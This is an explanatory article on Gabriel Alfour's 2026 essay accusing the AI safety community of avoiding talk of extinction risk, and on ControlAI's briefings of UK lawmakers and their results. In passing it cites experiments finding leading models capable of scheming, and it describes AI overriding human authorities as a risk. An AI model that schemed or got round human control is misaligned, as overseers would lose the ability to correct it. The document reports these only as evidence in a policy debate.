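# Gabriel Alfour's "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community" and the dispute over ties to AI labs

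## Who is Gabriel Alfour, and what was he defending?

Gabriel Alfour is an entrepreneur and campaigner who co-founded the AI research company Conjecture and advises ControlAI, a non-profit that warns legislators and the public about the dangers of advanced AI. On 21 February 2026 he published *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* on LessWrong, an internet forum where people debated those dangers long before the news covered them. The essay is about the loose network of researchers, policy staff, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Alfour accuses this community of spending a decade on respectable alternatives to the plain task of telling the public and lawmakers about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. "The Spectre" is his name for the undirected social process that keeps producing these alternatives.

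His remedy is the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). ControlAI tries to inform everyone in the democratic process about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and asks each person to take a public stance. Alfour has an interest here because the plan is his own, as he discloses in the essay's first sentence. He has also raised money for ControlAI, from donors who asked him why they should not fund the kind of project he criticises.

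### From GPT-3 to *The Compendium*

Alfour's background is in theoretical computer science. Straight out of university, he developed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy, according to the biography accompanying Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). He had long expected AI to speed up technology in general, but he began to worry about catastrophe after trying GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He joined EleutherAI, an online community that works on open-source AI, and met Connor Leahy there. In April 2022, Leahy, Sid Black and Alfour launched Conjecture to do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. The investors Conjecture named at its launch included Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Alfour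 therefore came into the field through the same overlap of tech wealth and safety research that his essay treats as a problem.

His pessimism is partly technical. He told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers share no standard vocabulary and have no objective way to tell which method works better. He distrusts testing because a set of tests covers only the failures somebody has already thought of, and developers then optimise their models to pass it. Once the known tests run out, the remaining failures are ones nobody foresaw, and nobody can tell whether a model is aligned.

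The rest of his pessimism concerns the companies. He said they spend heavily on lobbying and public relations to make each release feel like a small and harmless step, and that many people in the AI safety community are too naive to notice that they are in "an adversarial game". Hastings-Woodhouse reports in *Gabe Alfour on why AI alignment is hard* that Alfour concludes the world needs to prevent superintelligence for at least the next two decades.

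*The Compendium* (2024) sets out this worldview for readers without technical knowledge. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue there that AI progress now depends more on resources than on insight, so money alone can produce a lot of it. They expect that AI will at some point do every task a human can do on a computer, including AI research. Such a system (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could then improve AI by itself and soon reach superintelligence. Humans could not control it, and it could wipe them out through indifference. Making it safe would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, and the authors suspect there is too little time for them. One early reader objected that the document offers an analogy with smarter species instead of a detailed argument for extinction. The authors replied that several people, mostly very technical ones, had told them the same, and that they were working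 on it.

*The Compendium* also harshly criticizes the field itself. Its summary says that many safety and governance efforts "have been co-opted by the very actors racing to AGI". Readers of the 2026 essay have used "co-optation" to describe its thesis. The essay itself asks for directness and honesty, but the word does go back to a text that Alfour signed. Alfour had also complained about reticence before. In an earlier forum post, he and Leahy described talking to safety researchers, investors and politicians about a pause in AI development. They found that too many began by agreeing that a halt would be great and went straight on to a "but".

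### The community and its ties to the labs

Many of the people Alfour is writing about work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams. Others work for evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR and Apollo Research are private evaluators, and the UK government has its own, the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Think tanks write policy papers and help place advisers in government. Campaigners such as ControlAI and PauseAI appeal to the public and to legislators. Philanthropists fund much of this work.

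These people have known each other for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI. He also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first investor, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the movement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI. Amodei left to start Anthropic, a competitor, and Christiano left to start a research non-profit, which incubated an evaluator.

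Much of the field's money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given it more than $530 million since 2016, by the count in Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Most of the funder's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who was also a major early investor in Anthropic. His Anthropic stake is now worth over $500 million, and he reportedly moved it to a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his own employer, so he had little to gain by overstating these ties.

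People in the community accept that these ties exist but disagree about what they achieved. A common example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in a deal that put Karnofsky on its board. Critics say the grant sped up a dangerous race. Defenders argue from counterfactual impact, the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it. They say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and the grant at least gave a safety-minded funder some say. Campos and Schiff use the case to show why such disputes rarely end, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. They trace other disagreements to differing views of how hard alignment is. Those who expect AI to help solve it tend to favour the labs' strategies, and those who think it much harder want a pause. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark of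 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, divides the community more bluntly into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely" (the quotation marks are his).

### ControlAI before the DIP

Alfour helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI, according to the group's profile page, *Gabriel Alfour*. ControlAI started work in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", the labs' written commitments to add safeguards as their models grow more powerful. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI calls these policies a way to scale up without limits and takes credit for the summit's communiqué not endorsing them. In November and December 2023, the group fought a late attempt to exempt foundation models, the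 large general-purpose systems on which other products run, from the EU AI Act. It lists the defeat of that exemption as another achievement in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. Many others lobbied over the same text, so this claim is hard to check.

From December 2023 to June 2024, the group campaigned for a ban on deepfakes that would apply to every company in the supply chain. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 UK legislators endorsed the policy. A critic in the essay's comment thread called this campaign misleading, which Alfour disputes. Extinction was one of several subjects the group worked on in these years. Alfour describes the short campaigns as a way to start bringing in funding, and says the group later raised enough to concentrate on superintelligence. It began that work with what he calls traditional methods, and could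 not tell how much difference it was making.

In 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals for preventing superintelligence. ControlAI staff began taking the message to UK parliamentarians that autumn, and the group launched the DIP under that name in March 2025.

### What the plan asks people to do

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* tells its followers to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then to inform every relevant person in the democratic process and convince them to take a stance. These people include lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. Under the policies, governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit certain dangerous AI abilities, such as automated AI research and hacking. A company would need a licence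 to develop advanced AI, and would have to demonstrate before running a system that it will not use a forbidden ability. Countries would pass these rules at home and then work towards a treaty. Any citizen can take part in the plan without asking ControlAI's permission.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, published well before Alfour's essay and close to it in spirit, argues against other people's plans. It takes METR as an example. Suppose an evaluator's tests work perfectly and expose a dangerous model. The plan ends once the evaluator tells a company or a government, because nothing obliges the company to halt. The DIP is meant to cover every step through to an enforced ban. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argues the opposite in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He credits most concrete progress, including export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of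 people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. He says public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the job.

In Britain, ControlAI starts by cold-emailing members of Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, had no contacts in Parliament when she started. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers her meetings from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. She first looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to everybody instead. She followed up relentlessly and asked each person she met to suggest a colleague. More replied than she had expected. MPs have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituency work, so MPs found a free 45-minute explanation useful.

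### Inside a briefing

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met knew only a little about AI, mostly from using something like ChatGPT for simple chores. One staffer told her it was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She therefore avoids opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because she would have to prove it herself, as a lobbyist they don't know. Instead, she shows them a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then shows them the list of signatories, so that the claim no longer rests on her word. The list includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Parliamentarians sometimes remark that even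 Bill Gates is on it.

She then explains the technology in phrases that a politician can repeat to constituents. One, from *The Compendium*, is "AI is grown, not built". It means that engineers train these systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so even the makers understand little of what goes on inside. To show what loss of control might look like, she cites experiments in which Apollo Research found that leading models were capable of scheming. The essay treats such evaluators' work as avoidance, but that work supplies some of the DIP's best material. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

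Some listeners suspect the chief executives are hyping their product. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some lab employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. One parliamentarian was sure a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, so she asked them whether boards always work perfectly. She notes that British politicians are too polite to tell a guest that a meeting wasted their time, so she discounts their compliments and watches what they do afterwards.

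She mainly watches for an MP's signature on ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping science, growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep its promise to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not ask for a ban, a pause or a treaty. The word "extinction" appears only in the account of what the experts have said, so a cautious MP can sign without personally predicting extinction.

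Even so, the staffers and MPs who saw an early version all said that nobody would put their name to a text with that word in it. They thought it fell outside the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without losing standing. García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. But by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She remembers the first few signatures as the hardest. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and constituents' emails, sent through a tool on ControlAI's website, made MPs readier to listen. She also credits outside events, above all the spread of sexualised deepfakes. Her later account covers 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the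 sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

ControlAI publishes the signatories' names and then looks for something they can do. García Martínez learned to raise this early, after one parliamentarian interrupted to say they could go home very aware and still not know what to do. Members can speak in a debate, write an article, question a minister or sponsor a bill. ControlAI has a draft bill ready and has presented it to the prime minister's office. Once parliamentarians understood the problem better, García Martínez writes, the conversations moved on to a prohibition on superintelligence, and in December 2025 some MPs called for one in debates and in the press. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that touched on the threat, one specifically about an international moratorium. Andrea Miotti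 (2026) describes the goal as national laws against developing superintelligence and a coalition of countries that would enforce the prohibition with inspections and sanctions, much as governments now try to contain nuclear weapons.

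## What does the essay argue, and does the reasoning hold?

Alfour writes informally and leaves readers to supply some of the links in his argument. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence, extinction risk or what it would take to prevent them.
2. Before the DIP, many policy experts told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about these subjects, which lay too far outside the Overton window.
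3. ControlAI raised them anyway. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 lawmakers backed its campaign.
4. So the experts were wrong, and the Overton window was an excuse for avoiding the subject.
5. The community has produced such excuses for a decade. Each is defensible by itself, and all of them leave the public and lawmakers uninformed.
6. So regular a pattern needs an explanation, and Alfour's explanation is the Spectre.

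Alfour's claim that most lawmakers have not heard of the risk is well supported. García Martínez found the same in Westminster, and the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that also briefs officials, reports it from international bodies. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or staff the European Commission have never had a conversation about it. The post also gives the opposing view of Dean Ball, who prefers light regulation and thinks policymakers have heard about AGI and choose to dismiss it. Alfour's reasoning is weaker later, when he infers from a mistaken forecast that it was an excuse, and from many excuses that a single process produced them.

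### Attention, information, persuasion, action

Alfour describes political work as a pipeline with four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets attention with advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians. It informs ordinary readers through *The Compendium* and lawmakers through briefings in person. It has put most of its effort into these two steps and is now moving on to action. It deliberately skips persuasion, by which Alfour means getting people to care, because he finds it "literally the easiest step". People want to stay alive, so he expects them to care about extinction as soon as they know about it. Action is harder because one representative can do little alone and campaigners have to find something particular for each of them to do.

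This is why think tanks exasperate him. In his experience, nobody has made the case to politicians, yet think tanks worry about respectability as if politicians had heard it and weren't persuaded.

One commenter objected that persuading people usually means convincing them, which often takes further work after telling them what you believe. Alfour's pipeline has no stage for a lawmaker who understands the claim but doesn't believe it. Yet García Martínez spends much of her briefings on that problem, using a list of famous signatories and answers to sceptics. ControlAI does persuade lawmakers, but Alfour counts this work as informing them, which makes persuasion look easier than it is.

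His demands follow from the pipeline. He wants AI policy organisations to concentrate on getting lawmakers' attention and informing them, and to make sure their own staff mention extinction when they talk to politicians. Until the organisations have done so, he says, they have no standing to talk about the Overton window. "Practical compromises" can wait until campaigners know they have informed every politician, and he suggests public support for a campaign as one way of knowing. That measure works only if everyone who understands the risk goes on to support the campaign, because a lawmaker who listened carefully and then declined to sign would still look uninformed.

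### Five coincidences

Alfour says that when he explains this to people in the community, they usually nod along and then bring up a pet idea. It is typically a technical problem, such as testing models or working out what goes on inside them, or a plan to raise awareness without mentioning extinction. He ironically calls it a coincidence that these ideas never involve telling people about the risk, and he lists five more such coincidences. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join an AI company's safety department, and one who worries about conflicts of interest can join an evaluator instead. A policy specialist can join one of the think tanks that, he says, almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers. A philanthropist can fund any of these.

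Alfour traces the Spectre to four sources: people's fears and unease, a community that rewards over-clever plans, the techno-optimist drive to build AGI, and the self-interest of people whose lives are tied to AI companies. He thinks it is powerful because it feels to the people involved like professionalism, or like a clever way round the problem that extinction sounds too extreme, rather than like avoidance. He blames it for diverting money, talent and attention from honest approaches to ones that spare friends' feelings and raise insiders' status. The main harm, in his view, is delay. The public and the elites are hearing about extinction ten years late, with no groundwork laid, and the companies have used the time to get ahead.

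Like Alfour, Rob Bensinger has complained about the ties. He works on communications at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. When asked what was bad about its influence on AI risk, Bensinger pointed to Anthropic and to the movement's entanglements, especially Open Philanthropy's. But he thought the movement's net effect was probably positive, and was highly uncertain even of that.

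Alfour leaves the Spectre's origins for later, but he had already sketched a mechanism for the engineers in *It will cost you nothing to "bribe" a Utilitarian*, a spoof academic paper that he says captures something true. Suppose an AI company would gain a lot of credibility by hiring *n* safety-minded people. Together, they could demand large safety concessions in return. But each of them is a utilitarian and considers only the difference their own decision makes. If the company offers each a tiny concession, ε, they all accept because it is better than nothing. The company then gets its credibility for *n* × ε, which it can make as small as it likes.

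A commenter replied that rival companies would have to bid against each other and so offer more. Alfour answered that a growing supply of willing researchers lowers what companies have to offer, however many companies there are. He gave the example of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that set out to increase the supply. The model implies that researchers who join labs win almost nothing for safety, a claim that could be checked. But the researchers in the model take the job because they believe it helps, and their mistake is to bargain one at a time. Alfour concludes that they lack courage, even though they aren't avoiding anything.

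### Were the advisers making excuses?

Alfour doesn't name the experts who warned him. He says only that some mentioned "downside risks" and told ControlAI to work on "current issues" instead. A critic in the comments said it was hard to judge how wrong these experts had been without knowing who they were or exactly what they had said. Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026) tells a similar story about starting PauseAI US. AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement and that politicians would avoid the subject. Her account makes it more believable that such advice was common, though her experts are anonymous too.

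The best published case for caution is *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 post by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. In it, tlevin argued that people who talk about moving the Overton window forget that they can also narrow it. Policymakers have little time and judge proposals by signs of credibility and consensus. A radical proposal can therefore discredit its supporters and their more modest ideas, while a small success is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller. tlevin admitted to knowing of little systematic evidence either way and asked for some.

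This advice leaves room for talking about extinction. tlevin called the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk great, and distinguished it from demands that particular people take radical action. ControlAI's briefings start with that statement and a modest request, and leave a prohibition on superintelligence for later. This is close to the order tlevin recommends, so the signatures ControlAI gathered do little to refute the published advice. They are evidence against a cruder version, that politicians cannot bear to hear about extinction at all, which may well be what Alfour's advisers told him.

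Even the cruder version may not have been an excuse. The MPs and staffers who saw ControlAI's draft statement made the same wrong forecast about the word "extinction", and they had no careers in AI safety to protect or friends at Anthropic to offend. The forecast alone is therefore poor evidence that someone had those motives.

The advice may also have been right when people first gave it. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* (2026), an essay that shares much of Alfour's impatience, attributes the change to an outside technological shock, after which the public became intensely interested in AI almost overnight. Elmore also says the window has moved very fast in three years. Signatures collected in 2025 can show that caution was outdated by then, but not that it was a mistake throughout the decade Alfour complains about.

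On the other hand, *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* points out that cautious people can always say the time is not yet right, and nobody can prove them wrong because they never try the alternative. They may be prudent or merely afraid, and it is hard for them to tell which. ControlAI did try the alternative, so Alfour's scorn is partly justified on this point.

### Other explanations of the pattern

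The reticence itself is real. The head of CeSIA writes that among think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely in private, almost all obscure the subject in public. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes one case, in which around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters meant it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about a named risk would dismiss the whole letter. After going back and forth for two weeks, CeSIA declined to sign and submitted its own version, which named the risks. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its own website, which its head now thinks was a mistake.

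These people knew what they were leaving out and could say why. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* likewise recalls the strategy as explicit and constantly discussed. Alfour describes a process that no person or group runs, but at least some of the reticence was a bet by identifiable people, and others in the same discussions argued against it.

The head of CeSIA also lists more ordinary causes. Research brings more status than advocacy. Funders find research safer, because failed research only wastes effort, while bad advocacy might make AI a partisan issue or lock in a flawed law. Organisations fear losing access to officials who come to see them as campaigners. By one estimate quoted in the post, AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Alfour's account also allows for status and self-interest, but these pressures would exist even if nobody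 in the community had ties to an AI company.

Personal taste would produce much the same pattern. A commenter who agreed with Alfour asked what people should do if they love studying how neural networks work but would be unhappy doing political work, and slightly worse at it than their peers. They can easily choose the fun work over the useful work and tell themselves that they are reducing the risk of extinction. The commenter saw this as an example of the Spectre and suspected that other fields have it too. But if it occurs in fields with no AI companies, ties to AI companies are not needed to explain it.

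Another commenter, who doesn't work on AI, found the arguments for doom quite solid but noticed how many people think them absurd, and wondered whether he was the one mistaken. He also disliked the remedy, because every thorough way he could think of to stop AGI meant control over hardware, software and possibly private life, and he was growing suspicious of what governments want to do with technology. He thought it was probably the least bad course but couldn't feel enthusiastic about it. He isn't worried about respectability and has no employer to protect, yet he avoids the DIP and says openly why.

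Some people think the risk is lower than Alfour does. According to *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, effective altruists disagreed widely about it even when outsiders thought they agreed. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely isn't hiding anything by working on something else. This can't explain the behavior of the think tanks in CeSIA's story, whose members do believe in the risk, but it may explain that of many of the engineers.

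The five coincidences are also less surprising than Alfour makes them sound. He has listed what people with money, technical skill or policy training would do about almost any problem. Someone worried about climate change can likewise invest, do research, join a think tank or give to charity. The investors are the exception, because many people who fear superintelligence have put money into a company racing to build it, while few people try to slow climate change by buying shares in an oil company. Alfour's suspicion is most convincing for these investors and less so when he extends it to people with no ties to a lab.

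### What would count against the Spectre?

Alfour defines the Spectre by its results, which are alternatives to telling people honestly about extinction, so almost any other project can count as its work. Having good reasons for a project doesn't exempt it, because he already grants that every alternative is "intellectually defensible". His list of causes is just as broad. For instance, he could put the commenter's dislike of state control under "fears and unease", and so treat an objection to his remedy as a symptom of the Spectre.

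Some facts seem to count against Alfour's theory. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the evidence he uses most, came from this community. MIRI has since shifted its whole strategy to communications. People who had tried talking to politicians also publicly disputed the cautious advice. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes meetings in Washington that left its author thinking the Overton window was "extremely wide". A commenter on tlevin's post reported asking 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and said none had complained of ideas that were too radical. Alfour could call all of these exceptions, but he never says how many it would take to disprove his theory.

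Narrower versions of his claim are testable. If ties to the labs cause the silence, people with such ties should speak less plainly than colleagues who fear extinction just as much but have no ties. If the Overton window was an excuse, the advisers who cited it should respond to ControlAI's signatures by finding another reason for silence, rather than changing their advice as people who had made an honest mistake would. Alfour makes neither comparison, and because he doesn't name his advisers, nobody else can check what they say now.

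Alfour ends by addressing readers whose instinct is to reply "But that's only valid in the UK" or "But signing a statement isn't regulation". He recommends that they pause, because he says they have unusually clear evidence that the direct approach works and are looking for reasons to discount it. He concedes that the questions are fair and says he may write a longer piece about the DIP, but he asks readers to consider why these were their first thoughts.

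Readers can have an innocent reason to ask whether the approach works in other countries and whether signatures lead to laws. Alfour has just told them that it works, but his evidence is signatures from one country, and ControlAI's goal is laws in many. Anyone checking his claim would ask both questions. Even if some readers ask because they want to avoid the subject, their motive doesn't affect the answer, and he doesn't give one.

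He did something similar in the comments. When a critic said the evidence for ControlAI's effectiveness was weak, Alfour accused him of misreading the essay, suggested he had "simply got triggered" and invited him to pause. He was more patient with a commenter who called signing a vague statement "fake" politics, asking them to explain more fully what would count as real.

Alfour invites readers to treat their doubts as a symptom of the Spectre before he has answered them, though he has criticised others for explaining opponents away. In *How people politically confront the modern eldritch* (2025), he objected to political movements that blame everything on one vast impersonal force. He faulted communists in particular for treating disagreement as evidence that someone is an agent of capitalism, and called this "dehumanisation at scale". His essay on the Spectre is much milder, and he doesn't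 call anyone an agent of it.

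## Did briefing lawmakers directly work?

Alfour's evidence that the direct approach works consists of at least 150 briefings, 112 supporters and two House of Lords debates in January 2026. The first critic to reply in the comments called it "pretty underwhelming".

### Thirty-five MPs out of 650

The critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, so about one in twenty of the 650 members of the House of Commons had signed. The other supporters sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He picked five of the 35 MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One of them, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four he found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate.

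He also found a parliamentary motion of 3 February, signed by 33 MPs, that called for limits on AI chatbots to protect children and vulnerable adults. He argued that 35 signatures for ControlAI may therefore show only that a fair number of MPs dislike AI.

The comparison is a little unfair, because voters already complain to MPs about what chatbots do to children, whereas staffers had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Five MPs is also a small sample. But the search tested whether the people who sign go on to do anything, which a count of signatures can't show.

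Alfour replied that his essay was meant to show that the experts had been wrong, not to report impact, and that the critic had overlooked the briefings and the Lords debates. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but gave them little weight, because the Lords has little power and, by his estimate, debates five to ten subjects every working day. He didn't count the briefings as evidence either. He wanted to see many lawmakers make AI takeover one of their core issues, and he doubted that any MP had it in their top five.

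Thirty-five MPs are enough to support the narrow claim about the experts, but Alfour claims more than that. He says that ControlAI has "reliable pipelines that can scale with more money", and that he tells donors who ask about other projects that those projects don't work. He is comparing ControlAI with those projects, but he gives no figures for them.

The critic was also right that the Lords had not yet changed the government's position. On 26 January, the government told peers that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said much the same in December, adding that the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

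Other commenters were more positive. The head of CeSIA found the two Lords debates impressive. Another commenter had thought of the DIP as a desperate last attempt and now rated its chances higher. A third asked how many signatures ControlAI got for a given amount of effort, and whether ten times the money and staff would win the support of 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter who divided political actions into "fake" and "real" ones. The commenter counted signing a vague statement as fake, and thought a lawmaker may do it after simply hearing about the problem. A real action would be passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, which lawmakers would do only if they came to share the campaigners' view of the world. Alfour answered that everyone could already see there were statements and no laws, so the theory didn't predict much.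 He said his goal was a series of publicly verifiable political actions, each harder and more important than the one before. That is a better test of the DIP than the number of signatures, because it shows whether ControlAI's supporters have gone on to do harder things.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author took up the question of effort in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, looking at how fast each one recruited supporters, how many staff it had, and what advantages it started with, such as well-connected founders or a sympathetic public. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between Commons and Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited them in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Roughly three of its staff brief British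 politicians full time, which makes about 31 supporters per adviser per year.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

By their figures, about 48.5 per cent of politicians who hadn't backed the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. Dividing 112 supporters by 150 briefings gives 75 per cent, but that isn't the briefings' success rate, because some supporters signed by email without a meeting and others signed before theirs began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May. Even if each had been with somebody new, a 48.5 per cent rate would yield only about 80 signatures, so at least 45 or so of the 125 must have come by another route. The authors attribute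 five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. A rate of nearly one in two is still high, though it leaves out everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive.

Several of the eight campaigns are poor comparisons. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters on their doorsteps, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. The three below all asked MPs to back a particular proposal. The yearly rates are calculated from the authors' counts.

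| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (for a referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
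| The Big Ask (for a binding climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The authors conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient they found. Its lead shrinks when only MPs, who have the most power over legislation, are counted. By that measure, ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. It also isn't clearly more efficient than Zero Hour, because Zero Hour's staff numbers are too uncertain.

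On the other hand, ControlAI started with fewer advantages. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and the authors could find only one serving legislator anywhere who had already signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. It is impressive that three advisers kept pace with well-known campaigns from a worse starting position.

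The authors also rate ControlAI's request as demanding, which is more doubtful. The statement asks the government to keep a promise it has already made, and people can sign it for different reasons. The campaign's most prominent champion in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) is Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Many people who fear superintelligence would worry about that investment.

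Two of the authors' caveats matter most. First, they can't tell how many of these lawmakers would have reached similar views without a briefing, when AI was constantly in the news. They think ControlAI must have been the main cause, because only in Britain had lawmakers spoken out so strongly. But Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit and has one of the best-known government evaluators, so its politicians had other reasons to speak out. Second, collecting signatures is not the same as changing policy. The Big Ask campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, while ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails.

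Alfour had expected growth in the number of supporters to accelerate, but so far it hasn't. ControlAI gained 13 supporters between his February essay and early May, a slower rate than before, and at the end of July Ahmed still put the total at "more than 125". By then, however, ControlAI had moved on to action, the last step of Alfour's pipeline.

### From a signature to a bill

The first more concrete step came on 18 March 2026, when Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had input into drafting the amendment. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened vital infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The government would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs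 from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment.

UK Parliament's page for the amendment, *Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), still showed no decision on 3 June. MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted down another new clause, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Whatever happened to NC12 that day, members of the Lords called for similar emergency powers in September, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the call within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little good if people could still use it or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch'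 Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI wrote it. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can override or get round the human authorities. Developing such a system would be a crime, punishable by large fines or prison. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict the technologies that lead to such systems, and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. It turns the DIP's programme into proposed law, and backing it commits a politician to far more than backing the campaign statement does.

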